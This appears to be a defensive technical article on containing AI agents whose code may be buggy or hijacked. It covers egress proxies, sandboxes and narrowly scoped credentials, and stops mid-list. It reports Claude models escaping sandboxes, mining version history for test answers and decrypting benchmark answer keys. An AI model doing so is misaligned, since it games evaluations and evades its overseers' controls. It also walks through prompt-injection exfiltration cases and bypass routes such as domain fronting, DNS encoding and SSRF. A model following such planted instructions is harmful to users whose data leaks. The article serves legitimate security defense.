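# Defense in depth for AI agents when application code may be wrong or compromised

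## Planning for application code that cannot be trusted

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by using tools, such as database queries or shell commands. The model picks a tool, reads the result and picks the next tool, until it reports that it has finished. Application code means the loop that calls the model, the tools and their libraries, and any code that the model writes and runs during the task. Defense in depth means protecting the agent with several separate controls, so that one failure is not enough to cause harm.

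Suppose a software company's support team uses an agent that reads customers' support tickets, queries the customer database to see what each customer has bought, installs software packages when an analysis needs them, and writes reports to cloud storage. Its developers can test the code and tell the model never to delete anything. Defense in depth starts with identifying which guarantees would still hold if the application did anything its process is able to do. A process is a running program together with the files, connections and keys it can reach. If the support agent's process holds a key that can delete the customer table, then "the agent does not delete customers" only describes how the code usually behaves. Making the database refuse deletions from that key keeps the statement true whatever the code does.

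Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* splits an agent's risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do. The company says better training and safeguards have reduced the likelihood, but the possible damage keeps growing because people give agents more access as the models improve. Anthropic's developers now routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, a level of access the company would have rejected outright a year earlier. Engineers call the most damage that one compromised component can do its blast radius.

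### Bugs, takeovers and harmful shortcuts

Application code can be wrong. Many agents reach their databases through a small server built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools, and some of these servers try to enforce read-only access in their own code. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) describes a flaw in Anthropic's reference server for the PostgreSQL database that let the researchers bypass the read-only restriction and run any statement. Anthropic had retired the server a month earlier, but people were still downloading the package about 21,000 times a week.

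A year later a similar check failed in a server from AWS Labs. AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026) describes how a crafted statement hidden in content the server processes could run operating-system commands on the machine hosting a self-managed database. The statement uses an ordinary PostgreSQL feature that passes data to another program. AWS fixed the server, but in a companion bulletin AWS (2026) said the strongest control is to connect with a database role that has only the privileges the server needs, so that the database enforces the limit regardless of what SQL arrives. Both flaws were reported as security holes, but a confused model could also send a destructive statement through the same gap without an attacker.

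Code is compromised when it acts on an attacker's instructions. The attacker may get in through a software flaw or a poisoned package, as with any program. Agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which text that reaches the model as data or as a pasted request makes it follow the attacker's instructions. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls the attack indirect when the attacker plants the text in a web page or document that the agent later retrieves, and direct when the text arrives in the user's input.

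The security firm General Analysis demonstrated the indirect form on a setup very close to the support agent. In Willison's (2025) account, a developer asks the coding assistant Cursor to list the latest support tickets. Cursor is connected to a database hosted by Supabase, under a role that bypasses the rules on which rows a user may see. One ticket contains instructions addressed to the assistant, which may then run them as database commands. According to Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), the instructions had the agent copy private data into a text field that the attacker could read. The demonstration was staged, and no customer lost data. Willison argues that the attack needs private data, exposure to hostile text, and a way to send data out, and that this one connection combined all three.

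Direct injection can work through an honest user. In February 2026, during an internal security exercise at Anthropic, a researcher phished an employee into starting Claude Code, the company's coding agent, with a prompt that looked like routine setup work. The prompt included instructions to read the employee's cloud keys, encode them and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. All the runs used the same prompt, so this is not a general success rate, but it shows how little information a model has for recognizing a harmful instruction when it comes from its own user.

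In the remaining case, a model takes a harmful route to a goal that someone legitimately gave it, with no attacker and no bug in the ordinary sense. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to contain them, to finish a task. Others searched a project's version history for the answers to a coding test, and some worked out which benchmark they were taking and decrypted its answer key. The support agent might find its storage folder full and delete last year's reports to make room for this week's. Anthropic observes that more capable models make fewer plain mistakes but are also better at getting around restrictions that nobody thought to write down.

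### Why a check inside the application fails

The agent's own code can inspect each tool call before it runs and refuse the dangerous ones. This check is worth having because it catches accidents, but it cannot guarantee that dangerous calls are blocked when the code itself may be wrong or compromised.

A check in application code is part of the code that may be wrong. It may have a flaw of its own, as the checks in the two database servers did, or it may run too late. For example, Claude Code asks users whether they trust a folder before it works there, but between mid-2025 and January 2026 Anthropic received three reports of attacks that took effect before the user had agreed. In the most direct attack, a downloaded project contained a settings file with a command in it, and Claude Code read the file and ran the command at startup, before asking whether the user trusted the folder.

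Where the code is compromised, the attacker can bypass the check. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains that an application can inspect a command before launching it, but cannot monitor or control what happens in a new process the command starts. An attacker can therefore reach a forbidden tool through a permitted one. The standard example is installing a package, which can run any code its author chose during installation. The check inspects only the request to install a library, and the support agent routinely makes such requests as part of its job.

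A check also can't reliably stop a model that looks for another way to reach its goal, because the check covers only the methods its programmer foresaw. If the support agent's code blocks the storage service's delete command, the model can write a short script that overwrites each old report with an empty file.

Developers often add a second model to judge the first one's actions, or ask a person to approve them. Both checks help, but both miss some harmful actions. On a prompt-injection benchmark from the testing company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, but 5 to 6% of the time when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) explain that averages like these give limited assurance because a guard that correctly refuses 99% of unauthorized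 requests still leaves 1% for an attacker to search for. Human approval is also unreliable. Claude Code's users approved roughly 93% of the permission requests they saw, and Anthropic found that users paid less attention to each request as the number of requests grew.

The limit has to be enforced outside the application's control. The usual first step is a sandbox, such as a container or a virtual machine, that restricts what the code inside can access. The operating system or the software beneath it applies the restriction to every process in the sandbox, however that process started. A container shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with its host machine, so a flaw in that kernel can let code escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel, which is why NVIDIA recommends one for agents that run arbitrary code.

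Even within one sandbox, mechanisms differ in which attacks they can withstand. Anthropic lists six for the virtual machine of Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. Two operate outside the virtual machine's kernel and would keep working even if the agent gained full administrative control inside the machine. The other four depend on that kernel.

### The assumed-compromise threat model

A threat model describes what an attacker can and cannot do. If we assume the agent's application code is compromised, the attacker controls the agent's process completely and can read its memory and files, use every credential it holds, send anything over any connection open to it, and write false entries in any log it keeps. The attacker does not control the kernel or virtual machine software around the sandbox, the database server, the cloud provider's permission checks, or the control plane, which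 is the set of services where administrators define network rules, permissions and deployments. A guarantee still holds if it depends only on components the attacker does not control.

Those components are also software, and they sometimes fail. In Anthropic's experience, the widely used ones held up, while a network filter the company wrote itself failed. A plausible explanation is that attackers have been testing the widely used components for far longer, though the evidence is one company's record of the failures it knows about.

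The US National Security Agency's *Embracing a Zero Trust Security Model* (2021) recommends the same starting point for whole networks. It tells defenders to operate as though an adversary were already inside and to treat every application as untrusted. In one of its examples, the maker of a trusted product unknowingly ships malicious code in an update, and the customer installs it on schedule. Limiting the product's privileges, blocking network connections to unfamiliar addresses, and monitoring for odd behavior all help in this case.

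In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles because nobody, they argued, knew how to build a large general-purpose system without security flaws. The most influential is least privilege, which means that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. They valued it mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error, so they were planning for code that goes wrong. Two of their other principles, refusing access unless a rule grants it and checking every access to every object, recur in every control that follows.

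Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to an ordinary program, because the agent's job changes with each request. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an instruction to comment on a particular issue in GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The agent should have permission only to open that issue and write in its comment box, but nobody can know this until the user types the instruction. If the next request is to summarize the issue, the right permissions change again, and by then the agent has read text that a stranger may have written. The support agent is an easier case, because it does the same few things every day.

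The phrase "defense in depth" comes from the First World War, when the French and German armies built deep systems of trenches so that an enemy who breached the front line could still be stopped. NRC's *Defense in Depth*, a short history by the US nuclear regulator's historian, traces the idea in nuclear engineering to the Second World War plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington, whose designers spoke of "lines of defense". It dates the first nuclear use of the phrase itself to about 1958. According to Teitler's *DeMISTIfying Infosec* (2016), the NSA later applied the strategy to computer networks.

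In nuclear engineering, defense in depth means more than having several safeguards. IAEA's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996) arranges protection in five levels, from preventing abnormal operation to emergency response outside the plant. Each level comes into play when the one before it fails, and the levels must be independent so that a failure at one does not spread to the next. Prevention still comes first, because a plant that has left its normal state is harder to predict. Assuming compromise in an agent system is likewise no reason to stop fixing bugs or training models to resist prompt injection.

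### Four layers around the agent

Four controls can sit outside the application and go on working after it falls:

- Egress limits restrict the connections that start inside the agent's environment and go out.
- Narrow credentials restrict what other services will do for the agent, because each key is valid only for certain actions, resources, times and callers.
- Private ingress restricts who can connect to the agent, by admitting only known networks or identities.
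- Runtime monitoring watches the agent as it works, and raises an alarm or blocks an action.

These match what attackers find missing. Over six months, NVIDIA's red team, which attacks systems to test them, assessed multiple agents and kept finding the same weaknesses. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* lists them as poor control over who could use the agent, tools that ran arbitrary code, open outbound connections, and secrets stored in plain text. In some tests the network blocked outbound transfers, but the team persuaded the agent to reveal its secrets in the chat window, which the block did not cover. How well several layers protect a system depends on whether a single event can disable them all.

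The controls also differ in whether they prevent harm, detect it, or limit it. A preventive control makes the harmful action fail, as when the database rejects a deletion. Detection alerts someone to the action, which helps only if they can respond in time or repair the result afterwards. A control that limits damage allows the action to succeed but reduces its reach, as when a stolen key opens one folder instead of the whole account. The difference matters most for theft, because stolen data can't be recalled. An alert after data has been copied out is therefore worth much less than an alert after a deletion, which can be repaired from a backup.

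### What the support agent needs

Applying any of these controls requires a list of what the agent legitimately does. For the support agent it is short.

| Activity | Connection | Permission |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the model for the next step | Out to the model provider | Send requests on the company's account |
| Read tickets | Out to the ticket system | Read the support queue |
| Look up customers | Out to one database on the private network | Read names, plans and purchases |
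| Install packages | Out to the company's own package store | Download approved packages |
| Write reports | Out to one cloud storage service | Create new files in one folder |
| Receive jobs | In from the company's scheduler | Let the scheduler start a job |

The agent never needs to delete or overwrite anything, change a ticket, read payment details, or reach an arbitrary internet address.

The company wants to prevent three harms: data theft, meaning customer records reaching someone with no right to them; destruction, meaning the deletion or corruption of records and reports; and attacks on other systems, meaning someone using the agent's machine or keys to break into them, whether they belong to the company or to someone else.

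If an attacker takes over the process completely but the outside services enforce every line of the table, the database blocks attempts to delete customers, and the storage service blocks attempts to erase old reports. The attacker also can't use the route in the Supabase demonstration, because this agent cannot write to tickets. Attacking third parties becomes difficult because the network allows traffic to only five destinations, though the attacker could still target any of those five.

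The list is least reassuring about theft. The attacker can read the name, plan and purchases of every customer, including those who never filed a ticket, because the database role covers them all. The attacker can also copy those records into a report, where anyone with access to the folder can read them, and might also be able to send them out through any of the other permitted connections. The company could reduce the loss by issuing a separate credential for each ticket, valid only for that customer's rows, but it would have to build and run another service to do so.

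## Restricting outbound network connections

The safe starting point for restricting outbound connections is default deny, where the network refuses every connection unless a rule allows it. An attacker who has taken over the support agent needs outbound connections to collect stolen data, and usually to send in further commands. *Securing Agentic Workflows*, Dartmouth's summary of NVIDIA's advice, lists blocking outbound access first among three mandatory controls. With open access, an attacker could send out keys and tokens or start a remote shell, which lets them run commands on the agent's machine from elsewhere.

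Anthropic concluded from its phishing exercise that only controls in the environment could have stopped Claude from sending out the employee's cloud keys. Those controls would block the outgoing request regardless of its purpose and keep the key file out of Claude's reach.

### The path of one request

Suppose the support agent runs a script that uploads a report to cloud storage. The request starts in the agent's process, where all of it is in plain text: the name of the storage service, the method (such as GET to read or PUT to write), the path of the new file, the key, and the report itself. Developers usually set environment variables that tell programs in the sandbox to send their traffic through a proxy. Ordinary tools follow these settings, but a compromised process can ignore them, so the settings alone don't restrict where it can connect.

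On Linux, Claude Code runs each sandboxed command in a separate network namespace, a private network with no connection to the user's real one. A small relay program carries traffic to a proxy outside the sandbox. Anthropic's deployment guide describes a similar container, which has no network and reaches a proxy on the host through a single socket file. In both designs, the process can reach the outside network only through the proxy, and nothing inspects its requests before they get there.

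The Domain Name System (DNS) then translates the storage service's name into a numeric address. A DNS server receives only the name, and it can refuse to answer for names that are not on an approved list, but this does not stop a program that already has the numeric address. Where all traffic must pass through a proxy, the sandbox needs no DNS lookups of its own, because the program gives the name to the proxy, which looks it up.

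A firewall filters traffic by IP address, port and protocol, and here it serves mainly to prevent programs from bypassing the proxy. *Permission Denied* (2026), an evaluation of coding agents in locked-down environments, uses a firewall rule that rejects any traffic from the agent's user account that bypasses the proxy, including traffic from programs the agent has started. GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes redirecting such traffic to the proxy instead, even when a program has turned off its proxy settings.

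The proxy checks the name of the destination. For an encrypted connection, the program first has the proxy open a tunnel to a named host, then encrypts everything it sends through the tunnel. A proxy that does not decrypt this traffic can block the host, but not particular kinds of requests to it. After approving a name, Claude Code's proxy also looks up the address and refuses the connection if the name resolves only to local addresses, such as those of the user's own machine or the cloud metadata service, which gives programs on a cloud machine their configuration and often temporary keys.

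Finally, the storage service decrypts the request, checks the key, and accepts or rejects the upload. It has access to the full request and its own permissions, but a request from a hijacked agent can look exactly like a legitimate one.

### Why the agent must not control the exit

*Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) borrows its central argument from Ethane, an earlier system for controlling a network from one place. The paper argues that a network policy is effective only if all traffic passes through the point that enforces it. A guardrail that the agent can bypass does not meet that condition.

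Claude Code's sandbox restricts only some of the product's outbound traffic. It is off by default, and when turned on, it covers shell commands and the programs they start. Claude's web-fetching tool, local MCP servers and hooks run outside the sandbox, so its list of allowed domains does not limit them. When the sandbox blocks a command, Claude may also retry it outside. Depending on the settings, a person approves the retry, a second model reviews it, or it runs unchecked. Allowing retries makes sense for a developer at a keyboard whose tools don't all work in a sandbox. But if an attacker may control the agent, a retry could bypass the network restrictions, and administrators can prevent this by turning retries off. To cover the remaining tools, Anthropic recommends running the whole Claude Code process inside a container, a virtual machine or its separate sandbox program.

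Hosted agents can also have several outbound routes. Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* lists four levels of network access for Claude Code sessions in the cloud, from none to any domain. Even at "None", a session can reach Anthropic's API, GitHub operations go through a separate proxy, and traffic from connectors to outside tools goes through Anthropic's servers. Each route needs its own limits. The GitHub proxy lets the agent push code only to the session's current branch and restricts its GitHub API requests to the repositories that the user attached.

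Researchers have paid little attention to this layer. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) found one paper on network egress control. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) found that only some agents had even basic network filtering. Most of the evidence therefore comes from vendors' own documents and from outsiders who tested their products.

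### Filtering by address, name or full request

Filtering by IP address takes little computation and works for any protocol. It suits a server with a fixed private address, such as the support agent's customer database, but works poorly for public services, whose addresses change. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for running agents on the container platform Kubernetes, therefore requires rules based on domain names. *Caging the Agents* (2026) reports the same problem in a healthcare deployment, where somebody had to either keep updating the rules as providers rotated their addresses or install a controller that follows DNS. Large hosting networks also put many unrelated sites behind one address, so a rule meant for one site can allow connections to the others.

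Filtering by name avoids the updates and is the usual choice for agents. Its weakness is that the sandboxed program supplies the name. In domain fronting, the program gives the proxy an allowed name, then requests a different site inside the encrypted connection. This can work when one hosting network serves both sites. Anthropic warns that Claude Code's proxy may be vulnerable to domain fronting because it does not decrypt traffic by default.

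Filtering by domain name is also coarse. Docker, whose sandboxes filter this way, points out that allowing GitHub allows everything on GitHub, including content that any user can post. Allowlists also get long, and the one in *Permission Denied* has 205 domains, adapted from the default list for Claude Code on the web.

To check a full request, the proxy has to decrypt it and then open a second encrypted connection to the destination. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training a model with reinforcement learning, describes a proxy that does this. The proxy's rules match the host, path and method, and it refuses any request that no rule allows. *Codex CLI Network Proxy* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a read-only mode in OpenAI's coding agent that permits only the methods meant for reading and disables a type of tunnel whose contents the proxy cannot inspect.

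A program limited to read-only HTTP methods can still send data out by putting it in the URL it requests. Some sites also change data in response to a GET request, as Anthropic's *Cloud environment setup* warns.

Decrypting traffic at the proxy has drawbacks. Every program in the sandbox must trust the proxy's certificate, and programs that accept only their own service's certificate stop working. The proxy is complex software with access to all the traffic, including any keys in it, and whoever runs the proxy has the same access. Someone also has to write rules for individual paths and revise them whenever a service changes its interface.

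### A policy for the support agent

The support agent makes five kinds of outbound connection, and no single type of filter suits all of them.

| Destination | What the rule allows | Enforced by |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Requests for the model's next step | Decrypting proxy |
| Ticket system | GET requests for the support queue | Decrypting proxy |
| Customer database | One private address and one port | Firewall |
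| Company package store | GET requests for approved packages | Decrypting proxy |
| Cloud storage | Uploads to the reports folder | Decrypting proxy |
| Anything else | Nothing; refuse the connection and log it | Firewall and proxy |

A firewall rule allows the database connection because most database drivers ignore proxy settings. In Claude Code, a database client can therefore fail inside the sandbox even when its host is on the allowlist. The documented remedy is to run the script outside the sandbox, where it has the user's full access. A firewall rule that opens one port to one private address grants far less access.

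Before enforcing the policy, the company could run it in an audit mode like the one in *Avalon-M1*, which logs the connections the proxy would have refused but lets them through. This would reveal destinations the company forgot to allow before blocking them breaks a job. The log records only what the agent did, so a person still has to decide whether each connection belongs on the list. The proxy in *Avalon-M1* can also change a sandbox's policy while the sandbox is running. The support company could use this to allow package downloads during setup and block them before the agent reads its first ticket, but it would then have to install every package in advance.

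Many storage services use the same request to create a file and to replace one, so a proxy that allows uploads by checking only methods and paths would also let the agent overwrite last year's reports. The storage service's own permissions have to prevent that.

### An allowed destination grants everything it offers

The table still has a serious flaw, which outside researchers also found in Anthropic's office agent, Claude Cowork. Cowork launched in January 2026 with a short list of permitted domains. Willison (2026), in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, explained that the list was meant to stop prompt injection from sending users' files to an attacker. Two days after the launch, the security firm PromptArmor published a way around the list in its own *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*.

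The attack began with a malicious file in the folder that the user had shared with Claude. The file contained hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload other files from the folder to Anthropic's Files API, a storage service for Anthropic's customers. Cowork's proxy checked the destination and allowed the request because Cowork needs Anthropic's API to work. The files arrived in the attacker's account. PromptArmor says the attack exploited known but unresolved isolation flaws in Claude's code environment.

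The proxy had applied its rule correctly and the sandbox had not failed, but allowing Anthropic's API had also allowed uploads to any Anthropic account. Anthropic had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations, but now describes each entry as granting capabilities, because an attacker who controls the agent can use any function that an allowed domain offers.

In *Caging the Agents*, operations agents may connect to Slack's host for webhooks, which are links that accept automated messages, and to Telegram's bot interface. The paper claims that the agents therefore can't reach arbitrary webhook addresses. But Slack uses the same host for its customers' webhooks, and anyone can register a Telegram bot. A rule that checks only the host would let an agent send a message to an attacker's Slack workspace.

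Anthropic fixed Cowork by adding a second proxy, inside the agent's virtual machine, that decrypts traffic to Anthropic's API. It passes only requests that carry the token issued to that machine for the session, so it rejects requests that use a key planted by an attacker. It also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something on the caller's behalf. Anthropic put the check in the virtual machine because its servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. Because the proxy runs on the same machine as the code it restricts, an attacker who gained full administrative control of that machine could presumably interfere with it.

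The support agent's policy needs the same condition for every service that strangers can also use. Requests to the model provider must carry the company's own key, and uploads must go to storage that the company owns. Cloud providers sell controls for the storage condition. Google Cloud, for example, recommends policies that confine an identity to the organization's own resources. These policies cover only identities that the organization manages, but the Cowork attacker supplied their own. To guard against data theft through its cloud more generally, Google suggests setting up a perimeter around the organization's services.

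### Indirect routes

A permitted service can also forward data to a place the agent is not allowed to reach. DNS is the oldest example. If the sandbox can look up any name, an attacker can encode stolen data in names under a domain the attacker owns. Each query travels through the company's DNS server to the attacker's server, so the agent never connects to a forbidden address. The design in *Containing the Autonomous Operator* lets agents use the cluster's DNS service, so that service must also refuse names outside the allowlist. It would be simpler to remove DNS from the sandbox.

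If one agent session can write to a shared cache that another session reads, the first can leave data or altered code for the second, which may have wider network access. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cloud environment setup* describes packages cached across all sessions that share an environment in Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted agent service. The risk is lower there because the service installs those packages before the agent starts and sessions do not share a file system.

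Package mirrors can supply packages that a developer did not intend to allow. *Avalon-M1* reports this problem with Go programming tasks taken from existing repositories. The public Go mirror would serve any later version of the repository a task came from, and copies of the repository under other owners had the same version labels. A model could presumably have downloaded a version that already contained the solution. The developers put rules that block the repository and its copies ahead of the rule that allows the mirror. A package mirror was also involved in the July 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident.

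In server-side request forgery, an attacker makes a reachable service send a request on the attacker's behalf. The request comes from the service's position in the network, so limits on the agent's own connections do not apply to it. *SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, lists it among the classic bugs that tools expose when they validate their inputs poorly. Service features such as importing a file from a link can also allow such requests without a bug. Anthropic's deployment guide, in HexDocs' copy titled *Secure Deployment*, tells developers to make sure that an agent with broad credentials for an allowed domain can't use that domain to trigger further requests.

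A model provider may offer tools that access the web from its own servers, outside the sandbox's network. The web search and web fetch tools in Claude Managed Agents work this way. According to earlier documentation, the network setting did not affect these tools, but Anthropic now applies the customer's list of hosts to them when the customer chooses limited networking. The support agent doesn't need web access, so its proxy should refuse any request to the model provider that turns on such tools. Otherwise an attacker could leak customer records by writing them into a web address and having the provider fetch it.

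An egress proxy sends requests for the sandbox and can usually reach more of the network than the sandbox can. An attacker who controls the DNS record of an allowed name could point that name at an internal address and reach it through the proxy. Claude Code's check for local addresses guards against this, but before version 2.1.284 its proxy connected to whatever address an allowed name resolved to. The check still permits names that resolve to addresses on private company networks, because developers need to reach internal sites.

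### Tests of Claude Managed Agents

Pluto Security tested the network around Claude Managed Agents in April 2026. Its researchers started a session in limited mode with GitHub's API as the only permitted host, then ran commands inside the sandbox to look for a way out.

The sandbox restricted outbound connections in three ways. It had no DNS server, so looking up arbitrary names failed. A firewall blocked direct connections, and attempts to reach known public addresses timed out. The only exit was a proxy that checked a signed token on every request and refused any host not on the token's list. Removing the proxy settings from the sandbox did not allow direct connections, because the sandbox still had no DNS server and the firewall was still in place.

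The sandbox's settings exempted the cloud metadata service's address from the proxy, which could have given programs a direct path to the service. The researchers' connection attempt left the container, but a packet filter on the network gateway dropped it, compensating for the gap in the proxy layer.

A follow-up guide from Pluto Security describes the three barriers as independent, so that defeating one does not help with the other two. That is fair for attempts to bypass the proxy, but the proxy's list alone determines which hosts the agent may reach. If the list includes a host it shouldn't, the firewall and the missing DNS server won't block connections to that host.

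The token's list included six hosts that the researchers had not put on theirs: Anthropic's API, a staging copy of that API, an internal package registry, the error-reporting service Sentry, and two addresses for a service that switches product features on and off. None of them appeared in the configuration that Anthropic returned to the customer. The Cowork files left through the Anthropic API domain. Sentry also serves many companies, so an attacker with a Sentry account could possibly receive data through it unless the proxy checks more than the host. Any process in the sandbox could read the token, so an attacker could use it to find hosts to try. The attacker could not forge a token, and the proxy refused one that the researchers reused from a different container.

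Neither the current nor the earlier version of Anthropic's documentation mentions the six hosts, and the current version states that limited mode allows no hosts if the customer sets nothing else. Both versions may describe only the part of the list that customers configure. Pluto's follow-up treats traffic to these hosts as expected for running the platform. Anthropic may also have removed them since April. A customer who needs the true list can decode the token from their own session, as the researchers did.

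The documentation confirms Pluto's finding that new environments had unrestricted networking by default. Anthropic's *Cloud sandbox reference* now lists that default for environments created through the API, while sandboxes set up through Claude Studio start with limited networking.

The list of allowed hosts also grows if a customer wants the service to preinstall even one Python package. The customer must turn on access for package managers, and listing the package registry by hand is not enough. That setting allows connections to 36 hosts, including GitHub, GitLab and Bitbucket, where anyone can create an account, and Anthropic can change which hosts are included. The support company could avoid the setting by having the agent install packages from the company's own store during the session.

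### Damage through permitted services

Even with the additional conditions in place, an attacker who has compromised the support agent can still use five services, which hold nearly everything worth damaging. The attacker can copy customer records into a report for an accomplice who can read the report folder, because the policy allows uploads to the company's own storage. The attacker can also fill reports with false figures.

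Anthropic warns that when a poisoned tool result steers an agent into sending data out, the log shows only a successful, authorized call.

The firewall has to let the agent connect to the customer database, and a command that deletes the customer table travels over the same connection as a query about one customer's plan. A firewall that checks only the address and port cannot block the deletion without also blocking the query. The database can refuse the deletion if the agent's credential does not allow it.

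## Limiting what each credential can do

The support agent needs a credential for each of its five services. A credential is a key, token or certificate that the service accepts as proof of who is asking and what they may do. Each service checks the credential itself, so the limits on that credential still hold after an attacker takes over the application.

### How a service decides on a request

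Many services accept signed tokens. An authorization server issues a token by writing a few fields into a short piece of text and digitally signing it with the server's private key. The IETF's *RFC 9068* (2021), an internet standard for one common format, requires this signature and requires every token to state its issuer, its expiry time and its audience, meaning the service that should accept it.

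When the support agent asks the ticket system for the support queue, the ticket system checks four things:

1. The signature matches the public key of an issuer that the ticket system trusts. An attacker who edits a field, for example to postpone the expiry, breaks the signature.
2. The audience is the ticket system and not some other service.
3. The token has not expired.
4. The token's permissions include reading the support queue.

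*RFC 6750* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines separate error codes for a token that is invalid because it has expired or been altered, and for a valid token that lacks the permission a request needs. It also defines a bearer token as one that anyone who has it can use, without proving that they hold a secret key. The ticket system therefore can't distinguish the support agent from a stranger who copied the agent's token from a log. The standard discourages putting tokens in web addresses because servers are likely to log those addresses.

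In AWS, Amazon's cloud, a program signs each request with a secret key rather than sending the key. But anyone who copies the key can also sign requests, so stealing it has much the same result as stealing a credential that is sent with each request.

### What a scope can restrict

A credential's scope is the set of actions, resources, times and callers for which it is valid. Limits on actions are the most familiar. *Scopes for API Tokens*, from the cloud company DigitalOcean, lists permissions that each combine one type of resource with one action, such as reading account details. Customers can also choose a general read-only or full-access token, which automatically gains permissions for functions that DigitalOcean adds later.

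A credential limited to certain actions can still reach too many resources. Permission to delete databases, for instance, might apply to both a test database and the one that holds every customer's records. A resource limit restricts the credential to a particular database, folder or project. PostgreSQL also supports permissions on individual columns, so the support agent's database role can be allowed to read names, plans and purchases but not payment details.

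A short lifetime limits how long a thief can use a stolen token. It does little against an attacker who still controls the agent's process and can collect each new token as it arrives. It also fails if the process holds a refresh token, a longer-lived credential used to obtain new tokens.

Expiry matters most when the company needs to cancel access. A service can check a signed token without contacting the issuer, so it may keep accepting the token until it expires, even after the issuer has withdrawn permission. At the hosting company Railway, an API token stops working as soon as a customer deletes it. But when a customer revokes an app's access under OAuth, a standard for granting limited access to an account, the app's current access token can keep working for up to an hour.

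The audience limit protects against a dishonest or compromised recipient. Suppose an attacker takes over the ticket system and collects the tokens sent to it. If the company used one token for every service, the attacker could present it to the storage service and read or write files as the support agent. A storage service that checks the audience would refuse a token meant for the ticket system.

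Finally, a service can limit where a credential works. AWS's *Amazon EC2* documentation includes a sample policy that blocks requests to shut down machines if they come from outside the company's address range. A stricter version ties a credential to one machine. AWS's *How to use policies to restrict where EC2 instance credentials can be* explains that AWS records the private network and address of the machine that received the credential, and a policy can block any request that comes from a different network or address. The policy has to check both because separate private networks often reuse the same addresses.

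Tying credentials to machines takes some work. Under the basic policy, AWS refuses any request that doesn't come through a private connection between the company's network and AWS, so the company has to write exceptions for services that lack one. This restriction stops a thief who has copied a credential to another computer, but not an attacker working from inside the agent's machine.

### Working out the effective permission

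Several policies usually apply to one request. In AWS, a program takes on a role, which is an identity with its own permissions policy, and receives temporary credentials for a session. Whoever starts the session can attach a session policy that narrows it further. The organization can also set a ceiling for all its accounts. Leaving aside policies attached to the storage itself, the effective permissions are

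E = (R ∩ S ∩ O) − D

where R is what the role allows, S is what the session policy allows, O is what the organization allows, and D is everything that any policy explicitly denies. An action has to appear in all three sets and must not appear in D. If nobody attaches a session policy, S drops out of the formula.

Suppose the company's developers set up the support agent under a role they already used for their own work. That role can do anything with the company's stored files and change the account's logging. The organization's permission ceiling stops anyone from turning off the audit log. The company then adds a session policy for the agent, which mistakenly also lists permission to send email.

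| Request | Role | Organization's ceiling | Session policy | Before narrowing | After narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upload a file to the reports folder | Allows | Allows | Allows | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Delete last year's reports | Allows | Allows | Omits | Succeeds | Fails |
| Read the payroll folder | Allows | Allows | Omits | Succeeds | Fails |
| Turn off the audit log | Allows | Forbids | Omits | Fails | Fails |
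| Send email as the company | Omits | Allows | Allows | Fails | Fails |

Before the change, an attacker who took over the agent could erase the reports and read the payroll. Afterwards, the attacker could only upload files to one folder. The mistaken email permission has no effect because a session policy can't add anything the role lacks.

The agent could still overwrite old reports, because Amazon's permission to upload a file also covers replacing one. The company can prevent this with a storage policy that accepts only uploads made on the condition that no file of that name exists. It could also have the service keep every old version, and not give the agent permission to delete versions.

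The intersection applies only if the session is started with a session policy, which is optional. If the agent's own process may take on the role, an attacker can start a new session without one. The company's scheduler, which runs outside the sandbox, should therefore start the session and give the agent only the narrowed credentials. AWS's *Permissions for AssumeRole, AssumeRoleWithSAML, and AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity* explains that the caller's previous permissions don't apply during the session, so an identity that can do little except take on a powerful role is still powerful.

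Policies attached to a resource can add permissions as well as remove them. According to AWS's *Policy evaluation logic*, an action within one account can succeed if either the identity's policy or the resource's policy allows it. The session policy still limits permissions that the resource's policy grants to the role. But if the resource's policy names the session itself, AWS adds those permissions after applying the session policy, so the session policy doesn't limit them.

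An explicit denial is more dependable because it overrides every permission. In AWS's example, a role has permission to delete files from a storage bucket, but a policy on the bucket denies deletion to everyone, so AWS refuses the role's deletion requests. A similar denial on the support company's reports folder would also protect against a mistake in the agent's role. The company would then need another way to remove reports it no longer wants.

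These rules cover only AWS's own services. The customer database, the ticket system and the package store each have their own permissions, so the company has to narrow them separately.

### How programs in the cloud get their keys

A program on a cloud machine needs a first credential. Developers used to put long-lived keys in files or code, where anyone with read access could copy them. AWS instead runs a metadata service at a fixed local address that only software on the machine can reach. Programs can get temporary keys for the machine's role from this service, and AWS replaces the keys frequently.

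The original version of the service returned the keys in response to one ordinary read request. That made it a target for server-side request forgery. If an outside attacker could make a web application on the machine fetch an address of the attacker's choice, they could have it fetch the keys, as happened in the 2019 breach of the bank Capital One.

AWS released a second version, IMDSv2, later that year. AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities* describes its changes:

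- The program must start a session with a PUT request, a method that misconfigured web firewalls and many forgery flaws cannot send.
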